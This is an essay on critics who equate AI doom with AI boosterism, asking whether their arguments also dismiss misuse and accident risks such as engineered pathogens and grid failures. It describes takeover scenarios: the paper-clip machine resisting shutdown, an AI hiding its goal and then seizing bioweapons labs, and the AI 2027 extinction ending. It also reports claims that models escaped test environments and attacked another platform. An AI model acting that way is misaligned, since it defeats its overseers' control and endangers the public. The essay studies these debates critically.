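# Accident and misuse risk in the work of critics who equate AI doom with AI boosterism

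## Background: doomers, boosters and dangers that need no superintelligence

Public debate about artificial intelligence is often between "doomers", who warn that it may destroy humanity, and "boosters", who promise that it will bring abundance. Some critics of the AI industry reject both sides. They argue that both spread the false belief that the industry is on its way to building an all-powerful machine.

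The critics consider superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, a myth. Even if they are right, a terrorist might still engineer a pathogen with help from a much weaker system, and an unreliable control program might bring down a power grid in winter.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) sets out the usual story of AI doom. Developers build a model about as able as a person and instruct it to improve itself. It does this faster than people could, and soon leaves them far behind. The developers have also given it a badly specified goal, which in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example is to make paper clips. The machine takes resources from every other activity and resists anyone who tries to switch it off, because it couldn't make paper clips while off. It probably wins, since it is much cleverer than its opponents.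 This last step depends on the machine outthinking everyone, so an argument that no such machine is coming would refute the story. The same argument would not rule out the dangers involving the pathogen and the power grid, which don't depend on that step.

### Who the labels cover

"Doomer" is the critics' word, usually a dismissive one, for someone who warns that AI may cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. A booster promotes AI as a transformative good that companies should build quickly. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide written by the news agency AFP, counts among the doomers Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Its boosters include the investor Marc Andreessen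 and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips. Amodei warns about a technology that his own company sells, and AFP notes that his opponents call this hypocrisy. This overlap may be one reason the critics find the two camps hard to tell apart.

Many people fit neither label. AFP describes a cautious middle, mostly large firms such as Google and Microsoft, and some individuals combine views from both sides. AFP places Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, in the go-faster camp because he has spent years dismissing their warnings. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees with LeCun that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are an "off-ramp" on the road to human-level AI. But unlike LeCun, Marcus is worried enough about AI that he signed the best-known open letter calling for a pause in its development.

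In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe and dispute two stereotypes, one of researchers who care about present social harms and one of researchers who care about extinction. They find that the two groups do differ on a basic question. The group concerned with extinction thinks developers will eventually be able to build autonomous agents beyond anyone's control, while the other group gives this a negligible chance for the foreseeable future. But the two groups support many of the same policies, and both distrust how technology companies handle their responsibilities. People also disagree about much else, including whether companies benefit from talk of extinction and whether openly released models pose a significant risk, and a person can answer yes to both of these questions.

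### Capability and harm

The phrase "AI risk" conflates how capable a system must be to do a given harm with how large that harm could be. Marcus argued in March 2023 that the two need not rise together. His near-term worry was "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems that huge numbers of people use and that companies connect to other software. He wrote that power, which in practice tends to mean access, often matters most, and intelligence much less often, since even a fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world.

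Harm is catastrophic if it kills or ruins people on a mass scale, and existential if it ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. Every existential harm is therefore also catastrophic, but a pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe that humanity survived. The table classifies harms by their size and by the capability needed to cause them.

| Capability the harm requires | Limited harm | Catastrophic or existential harm |
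|---|---|---|
| A narrow or unreliable program | A hiring tool turns down qualified applicants because of their sex or race | A faulty controller blacks out a region's power grid in midwinter |
| A general-purpose model well short of superintelligence | A fraudster writes more convincing phishing emails | A terrorist group gets help in designing a pathogen |
| A superintelligence | One customer acts on a wrong answer and loses money | The system takes control of the world from humanity |

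The cells show what could happen, not how likely it is. Biased automated hiring decisions are the familiar case, and Bristow and colleagues object to calling them mere "misalignment", a word that makes a lost job sound like a calibration problem. The pathogen is the hardest to place, because people disagree about how good a model would have to be to make a real difference to a weapon-maker. Expert opinion gives some support for putting it above the bottom row. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a consensus statement from an international meeting in London that April, where experts warned that the models companies were already building were getting better at tasks such as pathogen design, which was lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires.

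If superintelligence is impossible, the bottom row becomes empty and the other two rows stay the same. To empty the right-hand column in those two rows, a critic needs further arguments about how much current models help weapon-makers or how grid operators use software. Such arguments may well exist, but a low opinion of AI's abilities is not enough by itself, because a model that keeps making mistakes is less useful to a terrorist but more dangerous when it controls a power grid.

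### Misuse and accident

The pathogen is an example of misuse risk, the risk that people use an AI system to do deliberate harm. The power grid is an example of accident risk, the risk that an AI system causes harm that nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described this division as the prevailing one in the field. Their examples of misuse include automated phishing and drones used as mobile bombs. Their standard example of an accident is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes, and they note that engineers are increasingly building AI into energy systems as well as vehicles.

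Zwetsloot and Dafoe also thought that the division between accident and misuse misses a good deal, because it covers only the last step in a causal chain. They cite a self-driving Uber car that killed a person in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. The death still counts as an accident, because nobody wanted anyone to die, but better vision software would not have prevented it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such causes structural. Their largest example is nuclear deterrence. If AI helped one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state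 might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. That could start a nuclear war even though no AI system had malfunctioned and nobody had obviously misused one.

The terms "misuse" and "accident" cover risks at any level of capability and any scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks as malicious use. It classes both ordinary unreliability and loss of control, which includes the paper-clip story, as malfunctions. On this scheme, a takeover by a superintelligence is an accident of the same broad type as a crash caused by buggy software. Critics who dismiss the takeover have therefore dismissed one extreme accident. The accidents and misuses that could arise from systems well short of superintelligence (capability-modest risks, for short) remain to be examined.

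Legislators have already written such risks into law without mentioning superintelligence. California's SB 53, from September 2025, sets duties for companies that develop the most advanced models. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a developer's model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. This includes a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A threshold of 50 casualties is low for the ordinary sense of "catastrophic" and well below anything existential. The law excludes risks from publicly accessible information and harms to which the model made no material contribution. That exclusion depends on what researchers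 call uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with other tools such as web search.

### From the 2023 letters to September 2026

The current dispute took shape around two public appeals in the spring of 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed. The letter asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda and automate away all the jobs, and whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might replace them. Propaganda doesn't require superintelligence, though replacement by nonhuman minds plausibly does. The first work the letter cites is a 2021 paper on the dangers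 of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, so its drafters were relying on researchers who would become leading critics of AI doom. Bristow and colleagues recount that the letter also drew deeply felt criticism from people working on AI's effects on society, who thought it gave too much attention to speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing.

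The other appeal was a single sentence, released on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and set that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. The sentence mentions no mechanism or level of capability, which presumably made it easier to sign. It also lists AI and pandemics separately, although one of the main fears about misuse is that someone will use AI to start a pandemic. The accompanying material, which is less well remembered, was a little broader. The preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), mentioned a "broad spectrum" of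 risks and said the short text was meant to make the most severe ones easier to discuss. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, named malicious use as an immediate risk.

In 2025 the critics' case reached a wider readership, mainly through *The AI Con*, by Bender, a computational linguist, and the sociologist Alex Hanna. Those who fear superintelligence also took a harder position. In September the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. About 134,000 people have since signed it.

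A year later the proposal reached the United States Congress. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency wrote safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill followed on 23 September. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

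Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mixes capability and harm in its definition of artificial superintelligence. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, a much lower bar than Bostrom's, which requires a system to greatly exceed humans in virtually every domain. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, a criterion that describes a harm without setting a general level of intelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, cites both AI agents that had escaped their developers' control and the recent use of AI to create new viruses, and warns of bioweapons that might kill tens of millions of people. Bioweapons are a misuse risk that would remain even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.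 The proposed pause and the new agency's power to have dangerous capabilities removed might reduce that risk, but the permanent ban for which the bill is named would do less.

On 8 September, between the announcement and the bill, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. After three years of research there and at OpenAI, he wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. That summer, both companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments, in OpenAI's case to attack the AI platform Hugging Face. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Coxon was warning about the future, and according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher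 Quits*, he does not believe that today's systems threaten civilization.

Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared this with the 6.1 million views of a nearly identical 2024 resignation post by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI. He attributed much of the difference to timing, since a public backlash against data centers had primed the audience. He also pointed out that repeated exposure can spread beliefs whether they are true or false. Audience size is therefore poor evidence for or against what Coxon said.

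Sceptics charged that talk of extinction makes the companies' products seem all-powerful. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported that Coxon had denied in advance that his warning was a "marketing stunt". The dispute was sharper on the left, because Sanders was an ally. Phillips (2026) collected the reactions in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, an essay for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. The British author Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public-relations game. Nathan Robinson, who publishes a left-wing American magazine, asked how AI could kill literally everyone on earth, and whether a robot was supposed to set up a secret lab and make a deadly virus. Phillips replied that a person can find extinction implausible and still conclude that AI poses grave dangers, and cited a warning by the governor of the Bank of England about risks to banking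 infrastructure. Robinson's question is a fair challenge to Hubinger, whose estimate concerns the death of all humans, but it has much less force against someone who fears that people will use a model to help them make a virus that kills millions.

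## The case that doomers and boosters sell one myth

The best-known statement of the equivalence thesis, the charge that doomers and boosters spread the same false belief, is in Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con*. On the second page of the sixth chapter, subtitled "AI Doomers, AI Boosters, and Why None of That Makes Sense", they call the camps "two sides of the same coin". They say both camps believe that the development of AI is inevitable and that the technology will be autonomous, powerful and, if people handle it well, beneficial in the end. Later in the chapter they call the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin or, in their own view, nonexistent. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) opens its reading list with both passages. The three published the list nine days after Coxon's resignation, because friends and relatives kept turning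 to them for reassurance.

Bender put the argument more plainly in an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*. She said doomers and boosters both believe that AI is imminent and inevitable, but doomers think it will kill everyone and boosters think it will solve every problem. She called this one position "with just a different twist at the end".

The description fits some doomers better than others. It fits the company heads who signed the extinction statement in 2023, since they were building the technology they warned about. Bender and Hanna write that nearly all doomers consider AI development a net good, and that many have built their careers on it, in a passage from the book quoted in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*: "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster." The description fits people who want a ban less well. Sanders, for example, supports a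 bill to prohibit superintelligence, which he would have little reason to do if he thought it inevitable. Supporters of a ban do share the boosters' belief that AI could become autonomous and very powerful, so the thesis holds for them only if that belief is false.

Critics support the thesis with four arguments, usually combined, about where the two camps' ideas came from, who profits from them, what language models can do, and what the public stops noticing. The arguments rest on different kinds of evidence, so a good reply to one may not answer the others. Critics developed all four with extinction in mind, and whether they also apply to misuse and accidents is a separate question.

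### Where the ideas came from

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace both camps to a cluster of seven ideologies they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Torres, who spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it, described this history in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

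Transhumanists want to re-engineer human beings into a superior "posthuman" species. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The Extropians, who emerged in the late 1980s, were the first to organise as a movement, and both Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to set off an intelligence explosion. Modern cosmists want people to merge with machines and remake the universe. Ben Goertzel, who wrote their manifesto, also named "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Rationalism grew out of LessWrong, a website that Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who want to reason better, and Effective Altruists apply similar methods to doing good. Longtermists drew the most far-reaching conclusion, that the most important thing anyone can do today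 is to make sure that future people come to exist. Bostrom has calculated that the future could contain at least 10^58 people living in computer simulations, and on this reckoning the 1.3 billion people now in poverty count for very little.

On this account, both camps want the same utopia. Boosters want AGI soon because it is the quickest way there, while doomers fear that a botched version would kill everyone now alive and destroy the utopia too. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres said that the two schools imagine the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Yudkowsky's life fits this account. Konstantinou's *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* describes how, as a teenager, he devoted himself to creating superintelligence and was at first "on the side of the machines". Some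 of the same money also backed both camps. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the AI company DeepMind, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which later published the letter asking for a pause.

Gebru and Torres make a harsher claim in their joint paper. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, summarises the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* as arguing that the movement to build AGI inherited its values from twentieth-century eugenics and that its members use the language of safety to evade accountability. The abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, adds that engineers can test a system with a specific application for safety, but not something as undefined as AGI. Bender and colleagues also recommend *More Everything Forever* (2025), by the science writer Adam Becker, as an accessible account of the ideology. In an article for *The Atlantic*, quoted by Religion News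 Service, Becker wrote that people who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as people who expect it to solve all our problems. He applies this even to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky co-wrote to stop superintelligence, because he thinks it feeds the same fantasy of salvation through technology.

The genealogy helps explain why well-funded laboratories adopted AGI as a goal before anyone had properly defined it. It is less useful for judging the danger. People can reach a true belief through a strange philosophy, and some reached this one by another route. Hinton and Bengio spent their careers on neural networks and began campaigning about the danger only in 2023. Torres also applies the label "TESCREAList" to anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies, which includes both Yudkowsky, who wants development stopped, and Sam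 Altman, who runs OpenAI. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether such a broad label is informative. Torres would presumably answer that the label is meant to cover both men.

### Who gains from the fear

In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Belshaw quotes the essay at length in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Vinsel complained that some critics accept a company's claims of extraordinary change and merely replace the benefits with risks. He had mostly outsiders in mind, including academics who win grants to study the dangers of each new technology. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* later applied the word to talk of extinction. Richard Seymour then applied it to the industry's own staff in Jacobin's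 *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), a response to Coxon and Hubinger.

Companies don't normally tell people that their products might kill them. To show how absurd AI companies sound, Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this as long as less cautious manufacturers exist. But a fire is a defect that makes a truck no better at carrying things, while the danger AI companies describe comes from the ability they are selling. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, summarizes the critics' reasoning before rejecting it. They reason that anything clever enough to exterminate humanity can surely handle a firm's office work.

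Investors are buying a share in a future technology more than a present product, so they take a threat to the whole species as a sign that the technology will be enormous. Seymour adds a moral motive. If somebody is going to build the machine anyway, conscientious people should build it before unscrupulous people do, so the danger becomes the reason to carry on. Gebru made the same point to Duran (2026) in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, where she said the "coded message" is that the machine god will bring utopia if the good guys control it and an apocalypse if they don't.

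Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, makes a scholarly version of this argument. Ordinary hype fades when the product disappoints, but promises about AGI concern a future so distant and vague that hardly anyone can check them now. They can therefore attract money for much longer, and investors can present a reckless bet as a duty to humanity. The paper is theoretical and draws on statements by AGI's leading promoters. It makes a plausible case that the fear is useful to investors, but it doesn't show that anyone spread it for that purpose.

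Amazon has used the threat of dangerous AI to advertise its own assistant. Religion News Service describes a recent Super Bowl commercial in which Alexa+ kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways. But the joke works only on viewers who don't believe the threat, so the commercial is weak evidence that sincere warnings help sell products.

Gebru also discussed regulation in her interviews in the autumn of 2026. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei avoid discussing "faulty, unreliable systems" and market their products as superintelligent, while lobbying to regulate themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, which usually means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Other critics use the phrase for nearly the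 opposite strategy. In the version Alexander considers the most popular, companies want strict rules because governments would then trust only a few well-connected firms to build AI. Companies might pursue either strategy, or each at different times, but a critic who calls both strategies capture needs a way to distinguish capture from ordinary lobbying.

A similar problem arises in Gebru's conversation with Duran. Gebru thought OpenAI and Anthropic had been escalating their rhetoric because they were about to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts, and then said they were now using the rhetoric as an excuse not to sell shares. Both may be true, but if the same motive would explain both a share sale and the lack of one, outsiders will find that motive hard to test.

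### Text without understanding

Bender's argument about capability starts from the distinction between a word's form, which is its spelling or sound, and its meaning, which is what somebody uses it to talk about. People rarely notice the difference because they nearly always encounter the two together. On her account, a language model works only with form. Its developers use a large collection of text to model which bits of words go with which others, and the model then writes by repeatedly producing a likely next word. The output can look like something a person might say, although nobody was trying to communicate anything. In a 2021 paper, Bender, Gebru and others called such systems "stochastic parrots", where "stochastic" means randomly determined. Bender and Hanna think that readers imagine a mind behind the text because it is difficult to read fluent language without doing so. In their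 view, the label "AI" makes this worse because it covers chatbots, photo software and programs that help decide who gets social benefits, and grouping them together makes each seem cleverer.

Seymour applies a similar idea to the paper-clip story, which depends on a machine that derives new goals from its original one. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. Developers train it to narrow the gap between its predictions and the correct answers, and calling this its "goal" only describes a regular result of the engineering. He thinks doomers start with this loose way of speaking and then treat the goal as a real cause that can produce new goals by itself.

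But Seymour's Jacobin essay also grants that ascribing goals to these systems "predicts well in a range of tested circumstances", which is a large concession. A thermostat with a faulty sensor will overheat a house without wanting to. The doom story requires a system to behave as if it were after resources, and to keep doing so in new situations. Whether a system would behave this way doesn't depend on whether anything inside it amounts to understanding.

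Bender objects to describing a computer as acting of its own accord, because doing so leaves out the people who built or used it and makes the system sound more impressive than it is. The reading list from Bender and colleagues includes Eryk Salvaggio's article "Models Don't Go Rogue", which disputes that OpenAI's models "escaped containment" in the summer of 2026. Her rule is useful for assigning blame but less useful for predicting what a model will do next time, and OpenAI itself disclosed that its models had attacked another company.

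The argument may also be out of date. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review, says the book's picture of AI would have been accurate enough in 2020 but has not advanced since. The reviewer adds that Bender and Hanna admit they don't use the technology they discuss. Bender told KQED that the worry behind the 2021 paper arose with GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020). Models have become much more capable since then. A description of how a system works can remain true even as people become able to do much more with it, so anyone who argues that today's models are too weak to be dangerous needs evidence about today's models.

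### What the public stops noticing

*The AI Con* opens with a meeting on AI that Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held in late 2023. He asked his guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that machines with minds of their own will kill us all, and their answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna say such estimates come from fantasy, not data. They call the language of p(doom) "a ruse" that keeps people in awe of the companies and too distracted to see the harm done every day.

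They contrast the meeting with two arrests in Detroit. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because a facial recognition system had matched his driver's license photo to footage of a theft someone else had committed. In February 2023 police detained Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours over a stolen car, though the thief in the footage was not visibly pregnant. Both are Black, as are most of the people such systems are known to have misidentified.

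The arrests show that bad software was already harming people while senators discussed hypothetical machines. It is harder to show that the discussion kept anyone from dealing with the software. After the meeting, Schumer warned of both immediate and long-term risks. Attention to one kind of risk may even increase attention to the other, if Lichtenberg is right that anger about data centers helped Coxon's posts spread.

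Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), by Branko Marcetic, makes a version of this case that doesn't assume a fixed supply of attention. It argues that exaggerated claims about AI have encouraged people to use it in war and health care, where it is not ready, and make people who don't know the technology more likely to accept its output when it is wrong. If that is right, hype causes harm directly, and doomers are partly responsible to the extent that they add to it.

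### Sincerity, and people with nothing to sell

The critics disagree about whether the people who warn of extinction mean it. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. Bender and Hanna, in another passage that Religion News Service quotes, accept that some signatories of public statements are genuinely concerned. But they accuse Musk and Altman of hyping the danger to attract investment in their AI ventures, and Malo Bourgon of hyping it to get funding for the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, because people in the industry have been saying such things for years. Tech Policy Press' *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy* suggests that people who hype a technology are often neither honest nor lying, because they need a compelling story to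 raise money and don't much care whether it is true. Bender and Hanna don't think the thesis depends on whether the sellers are sincere. They write that some seem to believe their own marketing, but "what really matters is that they can sell it that way".

The strongest reply is that many people who warn about AI have nothing to sell. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 10 percent or higher. LeCun, who is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Amodei was already debating the danger with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

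Alexander also lists people who gave up money. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He later became the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which everyone dies in one of its endings. Hanna cited it to KQED as an example of how the two camps overlap and, according to the computer-generated transcript, said that its lead author works at OpenAI, although he had already left by then.

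Some of Alexander's other evidence is weaker than he suggests. He describes Hinton as unaffiliated with any major AI company, but that was true only after Hinton left Google, which had bought his start-up for $44 million and employed him for a decade. Alexander also thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. But Tenbarge (2026) notes in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most, so much of that money was probably still to be earned. Academics can profit from alarm too, as Vinsel pointed out when he complained about their grants.

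Even with these corrections, a marketing plan can't explain why so many academics give the answers they do, or why Kokotajlo would risk $2 million. The argument about profit is therefore strongest when it claims only that companies benefit from a fear many people sincerely hold. Alexander's reply weakens the argument about origins less. If the companies grew out of a movement of believers, the belief should be older than the companies, and Amodei's debate with Yudkowsky in 2013 is what Gebru and Torres would expect. The survey is harder for them to explain, unless the movement's ideas have spread through most of the field. But it records what researchers believe, and Bender and Hanna object that there is little or no evidence for that belief.

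Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) argue in *Deconstructing AI Hype* that hype is a problem because it entrenches AI by concentrating power and resources in the industry, spreading AI rapidly across sectors and leaving the public with little say over where the technology goes. Most accounts, they write, object to hype because it is inaccurate and propose to educate the public. That fairly describes Bender and Hanna, whose stated goal is to make people resistant to hype. Chowdhary and colleagues instead recommend undermining the legitimacy of those who spread hype and building collective power to pursue other paths.

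On this view, hype would be a problem even if every claim about AI's power were correct, so progress in AI doesn't refute the view. For the same reason, the view can't support the charge that doomers and boosters are selling a myth. It concerns who gains from the warnings, and people need other evidence to judge whether the warnings are true.

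## What these critics say about biological weapons and cyberattacks

Critics who equate doomers with boosters are mostly thinking of extinction. They can leave out people who use AI for biological weapons or cyberattacks, mention these only as weapons a rogue AI would use, argue that the danger from such people isn't real, or accept that it is.

### Misuse they already accept

Bender and Hanna readily accept that people use AI to hurt others. In the first pages of *The AI Con*, they write that a doomsday scenario has already arrived for teenage girls, whose classmates can harass them with apps that turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. In their 2023 Scientific American essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they list defamation and deepfake pornography alongside wrongful arrests as the real threat of AI.

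Hanna and Bender's essay doesn't mention biological weapons or cyberattacks. But they quote a promise that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023 to curtail "the most significant sources of AI risks", and they read it as a hint at theoretical apocalyptic threats. The White House's summary gave biosecurity and cybersecurity as examples of those sources, so Hanna and Bender seem to have counted misuse among the apocalyptic threats.

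They also discuss misuse on their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, where they read out and ridicule papers and forecasts about AI. In *AGI*, Bender and Hanna (2025) discussed actors who had sold their likenesses for between $1,000 and $5,000 and later found their faces in scams.

In Bender and Hanna's episode *About That 'Dangerous Capabilities' Fanfiction* (2024), Bender and guest host Ali Alkhatib, a computer scientist, discussed a Google DeepMind paper that tested the company's Gemini models for dangerous abilities. DeepMind's researchers had cited a 2020 study by McGuffie and Newhouse to support the worry that persuasive AI could draw people into extremism. Bender knew the study and thought they had misread it. She said McGuffie and Newhouse feared that people would fill message boards with machine-written posts so that would-be recruits felt less alone. She considers this a real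 problem, but stressed that it is "not the AI doing it".

Extremist recruitment can end in killing, so Bender accepts at least one way a language model could lead to political violence. This doesn't require an intelligent model, because the posts only have to seem to come from people who share the recruit's views.

In the same episode she and Alkhatib discussed hacking, but with an AI product as the target. Microsoft had planned a Windows feature called Recall that would record whatever appeared on a user's screen, and a hacker had already built a tool to extract the records. Alkhatib pointed out that an intruder could search them for passwords and bank statements. Bender was worried about victims of domestic abuse.

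Most of these harms had already happened or needed only software that people already had. Hanna and Bender want policy to rest on research into harms of this kind. That approach works well for deepfakes, which have many victims to study, but poorly for a rare catastrophe, because researchers would have no such harm to study until an attack had succeeded.

### Weapons that only a machine would use

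Biological weapons do appear in the 2025 podcast episode about *AI 2027*, the scenario whose lead author is Kokotajlo. In one ending, an AI quietly spreads a biological weapon through the population and then triggers it with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. Bender and Hanna treat this as bad science fiction. They are most amused by the suggestion in a footnote that only a few people really died, since robots had scanned the victims' brains.

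They never ask in the episode whether a person might use a model to make a biological weapon, although Hanna reads out "hacking" and "bio weapons" from the scenario's list of AI capabilities. Bender reads out a passage in which the US Department of Defense comes to see AI as a critical advantage in cyberwarfare, and comments that the fictional president sounds nothing like Donald Trump. The only human-made bioweapon in the episode is an imaginary one that anti-vaccine activists blamed for a measles outbreak while selling supplements supposedly formulated by AI.

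In Jacobin, Seymour describes a similar scenario for how AI might kill everyone. A system picks up a goal that its developers never intended and hides it until it is ready to defect. It then copies itself to other computers and takes control of bioweapons laboratories, military systems, and perhaps monetary systems, which it would use to hire people to carry out its plans. Seymour replies that a language model has no goals of its own, but this doesn't address what the people who run such laboratories might do with a good model.

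Of these critics, Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, comes closest to accepting the danger. Jones repeats the charge of criti-hype against Coxon and Hubinger, and complains of no longer being able to tell a real catastrophe from a coming share sale. But Jones also calls the existential threat "very real", gives bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure as examples, and thinks constant exaggeration makes it harder for the public to take them seriously. Even Jones describes a rogue AI building the weapons, though the argument would work equally well if a human built them.

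In the podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) watched clips from a panel that Sanders had hosted on the existential threat of AI. Sanders asked why countries had not agreed on a treaty for AI as they had for nuclear weapons. Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher and the podcast's guest, answered that nuclear weapons exist and states have tested them, whereas nobody has built a sentient superintelligence. She added that nobody thinks a bomb has a will of its own, since people decide how many to make and when to use them.

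Bender agreed, and added that in nuclear treaties governments make promises about their own conduct, while in an AI treaty they would be promising to regulate private companies. The Biological Weapons Convention is a precedent for this, however, since it requires each member state to stop anyone on its territory from making such weapons.

Maréchal's contrast is a good reply to people who compare superintelligence with the bomb but a poor one to people who worry about misuse, since pathogens and language models both exist and a person would decide to combine them. Bender came close to this point when the physicist Max Tegmark, one of the panellists, argued that the cleverest species is the one that puts the others in cages. She replied that plenty of viruses and bacteria "can take us out", and the conversation went back to Tegmark. She was objecting to the idea that intelligence decides who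 dominates whom, but the same observation worries people who fear engineered pathogens.

Later in the episode Hanna gave SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, as an example of bad policymaking about existential risk, and complained that it had crowded out laws on discrimination, labour protection and copyright. But the bill's list of critical harms began with mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and people could use a model well short of superintelligence for either.

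The absence of biological weapons and cyberattacks from a podcast is weaker evidence than their absence from a book, because the hosts respond to whatever they are watching or reading, and Sanders's panellists were talking about machines that escape control. The table shows how each text treats these risks.

| Text | Response | Supporting passage |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific American, essay by Hanna and Bender | Does not raise them | The existing dangers it lists are "Wrongful Arrests, an expanding surveillance dragnet, defamation and deepfake pornography" |
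| Bender and Hanna, *The AI Con*, preface and first three pages | Does not raise them there, but describes misuse by schoolchildren | Apps let pupils "sexually harass and bully their classmates with a few clicks" |
| Bender and Hanna, podcast of June 2024 | Dismisses weapons with an argument and cyber tests without one | A model would help a bomb-maker no more than "literally any book" on the subject |
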